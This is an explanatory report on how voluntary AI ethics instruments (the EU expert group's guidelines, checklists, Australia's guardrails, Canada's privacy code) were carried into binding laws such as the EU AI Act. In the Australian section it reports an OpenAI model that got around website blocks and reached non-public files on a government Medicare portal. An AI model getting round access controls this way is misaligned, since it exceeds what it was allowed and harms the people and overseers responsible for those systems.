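# What Voluntary AI Ethics Periods Leave Behind for Binding Regulation

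## What the voluntary period was, and where binding rules followed

From about 2017, governments mostly tried to influence artificial intelligence through voluntary measures. They appointed expert panels, published principles such as fairness and transparency, and invited companies to sign pledges or work through checklists. Companies that ignored these measures broke no law. Some of these governments later moved to laws backed by fines. The European Union went furthest with its AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on uses such as hiring and credit. Elsewhere the move is incomplete. Australia has announced a law, Canada's bill did not pass, and Singapore has set firm expectations only for its financial firms.

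The voluntary period produced more than principles. Officials settled on wording, auditors developed ways to test systems, and researchers collected records of AI incidents. Public bodies hired people who understood the technology, and companies set up their own review procedures. A legislature that later writes binding rules can use this work or start over.

People disagree about which of these usually happens. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), describes the voluntary phase as a "living laboratory" in which ideas like risk assessments and algorithmic audits are tested before they become law. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on AI regulation, gives a less flattering account, in which many organisations that wrote ethical guidance for AI also used it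 to argue that no law was needed. The same document can serve both purposes. Only the later law and its enforcement can show whether the tested ideas were carried over.

### Soft law and binding rules

Lawyers call the voluntary instruments soft law. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University define it in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* as a programme that creates "substantial expectations that are not directly enforceable by the government". Principles, codes of conduct, private standards and company pledges all fit this definition. Binding rules are statutes, regulations or directives whose breach carries a legal or administrative consequence, such as a fine or an order to take a product off the market.

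Any organisation can issue soft law, revise it quickly and apply it across borders, while a statute takes years to pass and applies only within national borders. The weakness of soft law is enforcement. No government can fine a firm for ignoring a voluntary code, so the code works only if the firms that sign it have their own reasons to follow it. Gutierrez and Marchant warn that a programme without clear incentives will lose credibility. According to the 2021 primer, voluntary codes can change the culture inside an organisation, but critics find many of them tokenistic.

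A jurisdiction's voluntary period is the time when it governed AI mainly through soft law, before it adopted or announced binding rules. In the EU, this period clearly ended in 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The end is harder to date in Canada because the government introduced a general AI bill in 2022, which should have ended the period, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 and the country went back to relying largely on voluntary codes.

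Supervisory guidelines and harmonised standards also fall between soft and binding rules. Supervisory guidelines are a regulator's written expectations of the firms it licenses. They are not law, but a bank that disregards them can expect its supervisor to hold that against it. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act.

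A newer example is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act. An operator under investigation by the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, may offer commitments during its talks with the office. The AI Office can then issue a decision that makes these voluntary commitments binding and as enforceable as the Act itself. An operator that breaks them can be fined, and the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the operator complies.

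Several other terms recur in the laws and codes.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High-risk AI system | The AI Act's category for uses such as hiring, credit and safety components, which carry the heaviest duties |
| Impact assessment | A structured record, made before deployment, of whom a system may harm, how badly, and what its operator will do about it |
| Conformity assessment | The check, by the provider or an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale |
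| Harmonised standard | A European technical standard, written at the Commission's request, that gives a presumption of compliance to those who follow it |
| Notified body | An outside organisation with authority from an EU state to carry out conformity assessments |
| Assurance | Testing, audit or certification that gives others grounds to trust a claim about an AI system |
| Serious incident | An event that a law obliges someone to report; each law sets its own threshold |
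| Frontier AI developer | A company that builds the most capable general-purpose models |
| Safety framework | A developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them |

### The wave of principles

Canada's federal government funded a national AI strategy in 2017, and in the same year the Université de Montréal opened the public consultation that led to the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI. In November 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms that use AI and data analytics. Singapore's government added a model governance framework for companies in general in January 2019.

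The European Commission picked 52 people from industry, universities and civil society for its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements, including human oversight and technical robustness. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its Recommendation on AI on 22 May 2019 (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). The Recommendation has five principles, and 47 governments and other parties now adhere to it. Australia published eight AI Ethics Principles in November 2019, after consulting on a draft.

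By mid-2019 there was already enough of this material for a survey. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019), dated five weeks after the OECD vote, covered international organisations, technical bodies, five parts of Europe, India, China, the United States and the Australian draft. Lists from different countries contained much the same values, a similarity also noted in the 2021 primer. This agreement helped people draft new lists, but it makes the origin of later legal duties hard to trace, because a duty of transparency could derive from almost any of them.

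Governments kept producing soft law after the first rush. Australia issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024 and Guidance for AI Adoption in October 2025. *Australian AI Update*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, lists both alongside the 2019 principles as the country's main instruments. International instruments also remain mostly soft law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts the leading ones by legal force and finds one treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It classes the others as soft law, including the OECD principles and the regional strategies of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

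### How many programmes there were, and how few had machinery

Gutierrez and Marchant did the most thorough count of AI soft law programmes. Their team at Arizona State University searched for programmes from 2001 to 2019, found 634, and labelled each one against up to 107 variables and themes. About 90% dated from 2017 to 2019. The public sector alone wrote 36% of them, a larger share than one would expect if AI ethics were mainly a corporate exercise. Alliances of governments, companies and non-profits wrote another 21%.

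Only about 30% of the 634 programmes, roughly 190, publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Marchant, an advocate of soft law, reported the same result in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, writing that about two-thirds offered no public mechanism for delivering what they promised.

Even the 30% figure overstates enforcement, because Gutierrez and Marchant counted committees, indicators, commitments and internal procedures, along with the people assigned to run them, whether inside the organisation or at a third party. A company that named an ethics committee in its policy would qualify. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of programmes that advertised real checks. It could also miss mechanisms that organisations kept private, though a later regulator would find those hard to use.

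A legislature could inherit a way of working from a programme that had a committee, a test procedure or a set of indicators, but only wording, and perhaps the habits of the people who wrote it, from a programme that had none of these. If about 70% of the programmes had none, one would expect later laws to show far more borrowed language than borrowed practice, at least from the period up to 2019. The database ends in 2019, so it leaves out the testing tools and standards of the 2020s, which came with more of these mechanisms.

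The count also gives every programme equal weight, so the OECD Recommendation and one firm's half-page of values each add one to the total. It doesn't measure whether anyone followed either.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) reports that two authors predicted in 2021 that soft law would remain the main form of AI governance for the foreseeable future. The European Commission proposed a binding AI Act that year.

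### Telling inheritance from resemblance

Carry-over, which can be full or partial, means that something made in the voluntary period is later used in a binding rule or by the body enforcing it. Lawmakers adopt a voluntary standard if they write it into a statute unchanged. They adapt a voluntary checklist if, for example, they cut half the questions, add legal thresholds and make the result compulsory. If they write their rule without the checklist, it goes unused, regardless of its quality.

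The influence of voluntary work on binding rules is easy to grade when documents record it. Drafters sometimes cite earlier guidelines in a recital, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Officials may credit a pilot scheme in the memorandum that accompanies a bill, or an enforcer may tell firms to use a testing tool that a ministry built years before. Successive drafts can also show that a sentence in a legal text came from a voluntary code. Without such evidence, people tend to rely on two weaker signs, neither of which is proof on its own.

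A binding rule's resemblance to an earlier voluntary pledge doesn't show that the rule came from the pledge. In November 2026, Australia proposed requiring frontier AI developers to publish safety and security frameworks. Several of the largest developers had already done so voluntarily, so the proposal looks like a pledge turned into law. But California had already required frontier developers to publish frameworks under a 2025 statute, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks its signatories to write them too. Australian officials could have copied any of these or come up with the idea themselves, and the resemblance fits each explanation equally well.

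Sequence is the other weak sign. A country may publish AI principles in 2019 and pass a law in 2024, but the law may derive from data protection or product safety law, which existed long before the principles and which drafters of AI rules know very well. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the primary texts on general-purpose AI, the broadly capable models behind chatbots and agents, in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Four in five of the bodies with a role in governing these models had mandates older than the models, and duties to report incidents relied on channels borrowed from other regimes. On that evidence, anyone claiming that a rule came from the ethics period first has to rule out a cybersecurity, banking or consumer statute as its source.

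The order of events can also mislead in the opposite direction, because people write voluntary documents to prepare for laws that are already on their way. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is formally voluntary, but the Commission recommends it as a tool for complying with the AI Act. The code exists because of the Act, so anything the two have in common came from the Act.

A law that does not mention an earlier code may still draw on it, because drafters do not cite everything they have read. Concluding that the code went unused requires positive evidence, such as a rule that settles the same question in a plainly different way. Without such evidence, one can conclude only that the code's influence is unproven. Where a government has announced a law but not yet drafted it, there is no text to compare, so a tool that looks unused today may still appear in the bill.

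Even proof that lawmakers used a document does not show that the law would have been different without it. A drafter who cites an expert group may have borrowed its report's wording for a rule already decided on.

Some voluntary practices may also survive without entering law. Schwab and colleagues cite practitioners who expect "convergence through practice", in which customer demands and shared ways of assessing models come to work much like regulation. That would be a lasting effect of the voluntary period, but it would not count as carry-over, because no binding rule or enforcer would use those practices.

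### Where the law stood in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Early soft law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Expert group's ethics guidelines, April 2019 | AI Act in force since 1 August 2024. Amending Regulation 2026/1744 signed on 8 July 2026. High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. |
| Australia | AI Ethics Principles, November 2019 | Government announced duties for frontier developers and a regulator on 10 November 2026. Bill still to come. |
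| Singapore | Finance principles, November 2018; model framework, January 2019 | No general AI statute. Supervisory guidelines for finance issued on 7 October 2026. |
| Canada | National strategy and Montreal consultation, 2017 | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025. Bill C-34 on chatbots and a privacy bill introduced in June 2026. |
| South Korea | National AI ethics standards, 2020 | AI Basic Act in force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines. |
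| Japan | Human-centric AI principles, 2019 | AI Promotion Act of 2025 in force, with no fines for companies. |
| United States (states) | Mostly company and federal initiatives | Laws differ by state. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers frontier developers. |
| United Kingdom | Five principles for regulators, 2023 | No general AI statute. Existing regulators apply the principles in their own fields. |

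The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages, and the amending regulation moved several of the dates. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since 2 February 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement, began on 2 August 2026. A new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

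EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, citing late technical standards and national authorities that had not yet set up their enforcement and assessment arrangements. For systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, the start moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

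According to the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, the Parliament took its position on the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June. The change was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, but this is wrong because the Journal is the authoritative source.

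Under the amending regulation, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The voluntary period therefore has no fixed end for some products. For example, a hiring tool that a company built in 2025 under only its own ethics policy could lawfully remain on sale in 2029 without ever meeting the high-risk requirements.

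The regulation also softened a binding duty that was already in force. Under the original Act, companies had to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, because legislators decided that the stricter wording did not suit every firm and burdened small ones most.

The Australian government had dropped an earlier plan for mandatory AI rules, but in a speech on 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national standards for AI. White & Case called this a significant shift from an approach built on voluntary instruments. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, with legislation expected in early 2027. The plans dealt largely with the energy use of data centres and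 payment for Australian creators.

The safety duties came on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists them. Frontier developers would have to:

- keep security controls in place through development and deployment
- take responsibility for managing serious risks from their models
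- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- keep up with the standards as these change

A new regulator would enforce the duties with penalties the government calls significant. The government has not said how large they would be or given a date for the bill, and it has promised more consultation first.

On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. One, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), is that the government consider making companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, so accepting it commits ministers only to considering a reporting requirement. EconoTimes notes that the review's proposals are separate from the six duties. Later in November, a parliamentary committee's final report added more than 40 recommendations,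 according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

Albanese told reporters that Australia was "a first mover in this space", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The EU's Act had by then been in force for more than two years, though few governments have proposed duties aimed so specifically at frontier developers. Australia's 2019 principles addressed anyone who designs, builds or uses AI, but the six duties would bind only the handful of companies that make the most advanced models, most of them foreign. Even if the bill passes as announced, the Australian banks, hospitals and retailers that spent seven years with the voluntary principles will mostly still have only those principles and whatever older laws already covered them.

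Singapore and Canada have each given some force to AI rules without a general statute. Singapore's guidelines for finance are not law, but the Monetary Authority can consider a firm's conduct under them when supervising it. Canada has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019, which binds federal departments when they use software to make or support decisions about people. It does not cover private companies, as the lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have. The two bills of June 2026 are narrower in subject than that act.

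Among the other jurisdictions, South Korea comes closest to the EU, with a general statute in force and fines to follow a grace period. Japan's law is harder to classify as binding. It requires companies to cooperate with government measures on AI but sets no fine for those that don't, so in practice it is closer to soft law, although parliament passed it. California's SB 53 is binding but narrow, because it defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest developers reach.

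Schwab and colleagues' figures show that this unevenness is common. Across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law as of 30 July 2026. Sixteen of the twenty had something in place in at least three of the study's four areas, which ranged from risk assessment to incident reporting, but none outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The 22% cannot be compared directly with Gutierrez and Marchant's count, which covers programmes rather than provisions and is not limited to general-purpose AI. Still, soft law largely dominates, as Gutierrez and Marchant predicted five years earlier.

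Of the four main cases, only the EU has a general AI law, and the four provide unequal evidence. One can compare the EU expert group's guidelines with the statute line by line, but cannot observe an authority enforcing the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so the EU provides much evidence about wording and little about practice. Singapore is nearly the reverse, with a regulator and a sector but no statute. Canada has a binding directive for its own government and the text of a bill that died. The bill can show what drafters borrowed, but not how a regulator would have applied it. Australia has made an announcement, but there is no evidence yet of what its law will borrow.

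Older moves from voluntary to binding rules, in privacy, device security, aviation and online disinformation, provide some of the missing evidence. Some of the binding rules have been enforced for years, long enough to show whether inspectors ever opened the files produced during the voluntary period.

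## How voluntary principles became the wording of law

Canada's private-sector privacy law is the most literal case of a voluntary text becoming binding. Parliament attached an existing code to the statute almost word for word, and courts have had more than twenty years to interpret it.

### Canada's privacy code

In 1996 the Canadian Standards Association (CSA), a private standards body, published its voluntary Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information. A committee of companies, consumer groups and government officials wrote it, building on the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines. The code's ten principles include consent, limits on collection, safeguards and people's access to their own records.

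In 2000 Parliament passed the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act and reproduced the code as Schedule 1. Section 5 requires organisations to comply with the obligations in that schedule. The committee had not drafted the code as legislation, and it mixed commands with advice and examples, using both "shall" and "should". Parliament therefore specified in section 5 that "should" in Schedule 1 indicates a recommendation and imposes no obligation.

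As a result, legal requirements and recommendations appear side by side. An organisation *shall* make a reasonable effort to ensure that people know how it will use their information, but it only *should* tell them its purposes at or before the time of collection. A firm that informs people a little late has therefore, on the face of it, only ignored a recommendation, whereas making no effort to inform them breaks the law.

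Parliament also changed some of the code's substance. It removed the legal effect of the code's note on consent, which had left firms some room to decide when asking for consent was impractical, and wrote its own list of exceptions. It added a rule that firms may use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

The Federal Court of Appeal had to interpret this mixture in *Englander v. Telus* (2004). Mathew Englander complained that Telus, a phone company, published customers' names, addresses and numbers without valid consent and charged $2 a month to customers who wanted to stay unlisted. The Privacy Commissioner and a lower court had sided with Telus. Justice Robert Décary, writing for the appeal court, described the Act as a compromise between privacy and the needs of business. He wrote that Schedule 1, because of its "non-legal drafting", did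 not suit the rigorous reading that courts normally give a statute, so "flexibility, common sense and pragmatism" would guide the court.

Telus still lost on the main point. The court held that new customers had not given informed consent, because Telus had not told them when they signed up about all the uses it would make of their details or that they could opt out. The court did allow Telus to keep charging the monthly fee.

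The copied code was therefore enforceable, but firms had to comply with a text that judges read more loosely than other legislation. The 2022 bill that contained Canada's proposed AI act would also have replaced Schedule 1 with ordinary statutory sections, but the bill lapsed.

### The seven requirements after 2019

In the AI Act, EU legislators rewrote some of the Ethics Guidelines' seven requirements as duties, summarised all seven in a recital and left those that did not become duties to voluntary codes.

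There is good documentary evidence that the drafters of the AI Act worked from the Guidelines. In the memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission described the proposed duties for high-risk systems as derived from them (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206*, 2021). In the final Act, the rules for high-risk systems "should also take into account" the Guidelines (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 7*). Both texts followed a White Paper of February 2020, which the Commission has called "largely inspired" by the expert group's work.

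The table sets the seven requirements from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) beside Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text of those articles.

| 2019 requirement | Duty for high-risk systems | What those articles leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system | Users' own ability to make informed choices |
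| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity; Article 9: risk management | Reproducible results |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of training, validation and test data | Most of privacy, which data protection law already covered |
| Transparency | Article 12: automatic logs; Article 13: instructions for deployers | Explanations for the people affected |
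| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: look for bias in data and correct it | Diverse design teams, public participation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | All of it |
| Accountability | Article 11: technical documentation; Article 12: logs | Redress for people harmed |

Marco Pasqua, writing for BIICL, traces the Act's rules on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to the Guidelines. He doesn't compare the texts clause by clause, and they match unevenly. On transparency, the expert group wanted AI decisions explained in a way that suited the people concerned, while Article 13 requires makers to inform deployers, the organisations that use the system. The maker of a hiring tool has to give the employer instructions covering accuracy, known risks and how to interpret results. Article 13 doesn't require the maker to tell rejected applicants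 anything, although other parts of the Act give people a right to an explanation of some decisions and require that chatbots be identified as machines.

Some demands became weaker as drafters made them enforceable. Under the Guidelines, a safe system needed a fallback plan. In Article 15, backup or fail-safe plans are one way a maker "may" achieve robustness. Training data must be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", which is probably as much as could be required by law of data collected at scale.

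*Recital 27*, which summarises the Guidelines, lists seven principles but explains all except accountability (artificialintelligenceact.eu). It calls them "non-binding ethical principles", whereas the expert group had called them requirements, a word the Act reserves for Articles 8 to 15. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but no authority can fine a company for failing to follow the recital.

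artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95* contains the parts that stayed voluntary. The AI Office and national governments must help organisations draw up codes of conduct on subjects such as environmental sustainability, AI literacy, inclusive design teams, the protection of vulnerable people and the Guidelines themselves. The article also encourages makers of lower-risk systems to apply the high-risk requirements voluntarily.

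This matters because the expert group wrote for AI in general. *The "Governance Turn" in EU Digital Policy* (Stockreiter, 2025) cites an estimate from an interview with an Amnesty adviser that about 80% of AI systems in the EU fall into the Act's lower-risk categories. The figure is rough, but for the makers of most systems, the Guidelines' demands on data quality and oversight are as voluntary as they were in 2019. The Act covers environmental well-being slightly better than the table suggests, since it requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption.

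### Human oversight, from the Guidelines to Article 14

The expert group described three ways for people to oversee an AI system. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision, though the group conceded that this was often neither possible nor desirable. A human "on the loop" can intervene during design and monitor the system as it runs. A human "in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic and social effects, and decides when to use it. The group added that the less oversight people can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs.

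Article 14 doesn't use these three labels. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
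- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure

The fourth ability comes almost directly from the Guidelines' account of a human in command, which included deciding not to use a system "in a particular situation" and being able to override its decisions. The checklist at the back of the 2019 Guidelines included both stop buttons and over-reliance. But emergency stops are much older than AI ethics, and EU machinery law already required them, so the stop button could have had two sources.

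Legislators added rules on who must act. The maker has to build oversight into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Legislators also used the technical term for over-reliance, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that responsibility for it is divided unevenly between makers and deployers.

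The most concrete addition concerns systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which is more specific than anything in the 2019 text. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses, so it may not apply where a false match could do the most damage.

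Most of what the drafters dropped concerned the broader purpose of oversight. The expert group justified oversight by human autonomy and wanted it to cover a system's effects on society. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise the risks a particular product poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. The drafters also dropped the rule that less oversight calls for more testing, although oversight measures must still match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

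Article 14 also mainly governs how systems are designed. The maker of a ranking tool must give recruiters the means to reject its rankings, but has not necessarily broken the article if a recruiter accepts every ranking all year. It is not yet known whether regulators will look at how often people overrule a system, because these duties do not apply until December 2027.

### A definition from the OECD

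The EU's expert group published a separate definition of AI alongside the Guidelines, describing systems that perceive their environment, reason about it and choose actions to reach a goal. Instead of using this definition, the Commission's 2021 proposal described software made with techniques listed in an annex, from machine learning to statistical methods. The proposal already borrowed from the OECD's 2019 wording, including its reference to "human-defined objectives".

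The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached their deal. In the new version, an AI system is machine-based and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act's definition repeats that phrase and the OECD's list of outputs, "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Drafters moved the OECD's separate sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness into the main one and adjusted it. They wrote in Recital 12 that the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations.

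This is the closest the Act came to adopting soft law unchanged. Influence also ran in both directions, with member governments partly writing text for their own use. Press reports at the time described the OECD's revision as intended to inform the EU's negotiations.

### Did product safety law matter more?

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius traced the Act to a different source in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They compared the Commission's draft with four decades of EU product safety law and found that its high-risk regime follows the New Legislative Framework, a 2008 template for regulating goods such as toys and lifts. Under that template, a manufacturer checks its product against essential legal requirements, often without an outside inspector, then puts a CE mark on it and may sell it across the EU.

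Article 9 of the EU's AI Act copies wording from the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, and the Ethics Guidelines contain no passage nearly as close. Article 9 defines risk management as a "continuous iterative process planned and run throughout the entire lifecycle" of a system, while the 2017 regulation requires a "continuous iterative process throughout the entire lifecycle of a device". Both require makers to analyse known and foreseeable dangers, consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and use data gathered after sale. Both also require the residual risk "associated with each hazard" to be acceptable. Makers must first reduce risks through design, then protect against those that remain, then inform and train users.

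The White Paper helps to date the borrowing. Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes white paper on AI* (2020) lists its six types of requirement as training data, record-keeping, information about the system, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and remote biometric identification. Articles 10 to 15 cover nearly the same topics, but the list has no counterpart to the risk management system in Article 9. The Commission seems to have added that requirement after February 2020, while turning its ideas into a product law.

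Ethics work had more influence on the subjects that product law had neglected. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) noted that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight, which became the subjects of Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act. Product law supplied the structure, the enforcement model and most of Article 9, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius are right about how the Act works. Without the ethics period, the Act would probably still have required risk management and technical files, but an article on human oversight of hiring software seems less likely.

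The Commission named the expert group as its source, but the group itself drew on a common stock of ideas. Burri's *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* describes ethical norms spreading into law gradually, "with plenty of back and forth", and traces them from British robotics principles of 2010 through engineers' associations and company codes.

The Act's product form also affected which ideas it could include. Article 9 covers only risks that a maker can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. That includes a hiring tool's bias against older applicants, but not the effect of automated hiring on a whole labour market. Stockreiter, who interviewed 16 officials, experts and campaigners, argues that tools based on internal market law cannot adequately address ethical and societal effects and leave technology companies considerable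 leeway. This may be why societal well-being is the one requirement without a duty in Articles 9 to 15. But legislators could have put such a duty elsewhere in the Act, so the product form can't be the whole explanation.

### Australia's guardrails and the six duties

Australia published two lists of ten guardrails on the same day in September 2024. One was the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, for any organisation using AI. The other was a proposal for mandatory guardrails covering high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The first nine guardrails were the same in both:

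1. accountability processes, which organisations should publish
2. risk management
3. protection of AI systems, and data governance
4. testing and monitoring
5. human control or intervention
6. informing end users
7. ways for affected people to challenge decisions
8. sharing information along the supply chain
9. records that allow others to check compliance

Only the tenth differed. The voluntary standard called for engaging stakeholders, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. The mandatory version replaced this with conformity assessments to demonstrate and certify compliance.

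Nine of the ten items on the voluntary and mandatory lists matched. But officials wrote the two lists together, partly so that firms could prepare for the rules they expected, so the overlap can't show that voluntary use had tested anything. The government abandoned the mandatory version in its National AI Plan of December 2025. By then it had published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which, according to BIICL, reduced the voluntary material to six practices while building on the ten guardrails.

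The six duties announced on 10 November 2026 differ from those six practices, although both lists cover risk management. The duties compare with the 2024 guardrails as follows.

| Duty for frontier developers | Nearest guardrail of 2024 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Manage serious risks from models | 2: risk management | Close |
| Keep security controls through development and deployment | 3: protection of AI systems | Partial |
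| Publish safety and security frameworks | 1: published accountability process | Partial |
| Allow independent evaluations | 10, mandatory list only: conformity assessment | Partial |
| Report incidents quickly | None | None |
| Keep up with changing standards | None | None |

On a generous count, four of the six duties have a precursor in the guardrails, and only three have one in the voluntary list. On a strict count, only one duty has a precursor. Even that match is weak evidence of influence, since almost every AI policy written since 2019 includes risk management.

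Some of the duties more likely came from the breach of the Medicare statistics portal. According to EconoTimes, the OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines when it got around website blocks and reached non-public files. A duty to notify the government quickly, which Xinhua describes as mandatory, addresses such a breach much more directly than any guardrail did. The review of the breach also recommended considering criminal penalties for the worst violations, which neither 2024 list had included.

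Guardrails 6 and 7, on informing end users and letting affected people challenge decisions, are the ones with no counterpart among the six duties, and they remain voluntary.

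## From self-assessment checklists to required impact assessments

An organisation can sign a set of principles without changing anything, but a self-assessment checklist requires the people who build or run an AI system to answer questions about it, such as what data it uses, whom its mistakes could hurt and whether a person can overrule it. Colleagues from the legal or privacy office may help. The evidence is mostly the team's own account, and in a voluntary scheme nobody outside the organisation has to read it.

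Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, bases the promise of ethics audits on three ideas: regular, transparent procedures improve governance, early checks prevent harm, and an auditor independent of the organisation judges it more objectively. A self-assessment can provide regular procedures and early checks, but not independence. He also warns that without agreed practices, a claim to have audited a system is hard to verify and may create a false sense of security.

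A government that makes a checklist compulsory has to decide who reads the answers, what proof they can demand and what happens after a bad result. Canada decided this for its own departments in 2019, while the EU was still testing a voluntary checklist.

### The EU's list and its pilot

The EU's expert group included a draft checklist in its 2019 Ethics Guidelines, with questions under each of the seven requirements. The group revised the draft after a pilot and, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, presented the final version on 17 July 2020. The group suggested that a mixed team answer the questions, including developers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who would work with the system. Many of the questions begin "Did you", and a team can answer yes without attaching anything. An online version turns the answers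 into a chart of how well the system does on each requirement, but no authority collects the results.

The pilot of the assessment list ran in the second half of 2019. More than 450 stakeholders had registered shortly before sign-up closed, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Is your AI trustworthy?*. The European Commission later counted more than 350 participants. Its *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists three ways to respond: an online survey, an exchange of good practice on the Commission's AI forum, and in-depth interviews. DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* reports fifty interviews, all with selected companies.

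This feedback could show whether people found the checklist's questions clear, relevant and complete. The pilot did not test whether the participants' systems met the seven requirements, whether answering changed anyone's design, or whether two teams would give the same answers about the same system. The participants had also volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI ethics than the average firm.

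The Commission later gave the pilot more weight. In the 2021 memorandum that credited the Guidelines, it described them as "piloted by more than 350 organisations" and called the proposed requirements "already state-of-the-art for many diligent operators". But the participants had piloted only the checklist, one part of the Guidelines, and they did so before anyone had drafted the legal requirements. Many diligent firms may well have been doing these things already, but the pilot was not designed to test whether they were.

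The feedback had one traceable effect. The Commission credited it for the White Paper's finding that existing law had gaps, which Articles 12 to 14 of the Act later filled. The participants therefore helped show where new duties were needed, although an ordinary consultation could have produced the same finding.

### The fundamental rights assessment in Article 27

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the closest thing in the AI Act to a compulsory checklist. Under the text adopted in 2024, three kinds of deployer must complete one before they first use a high-risk system: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool does not have to complete one.

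The deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and what harms they face. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results, on a template that the AI Office has to develop, to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The duty takes effect in December 2027, along with the other duties for high-risk uses.

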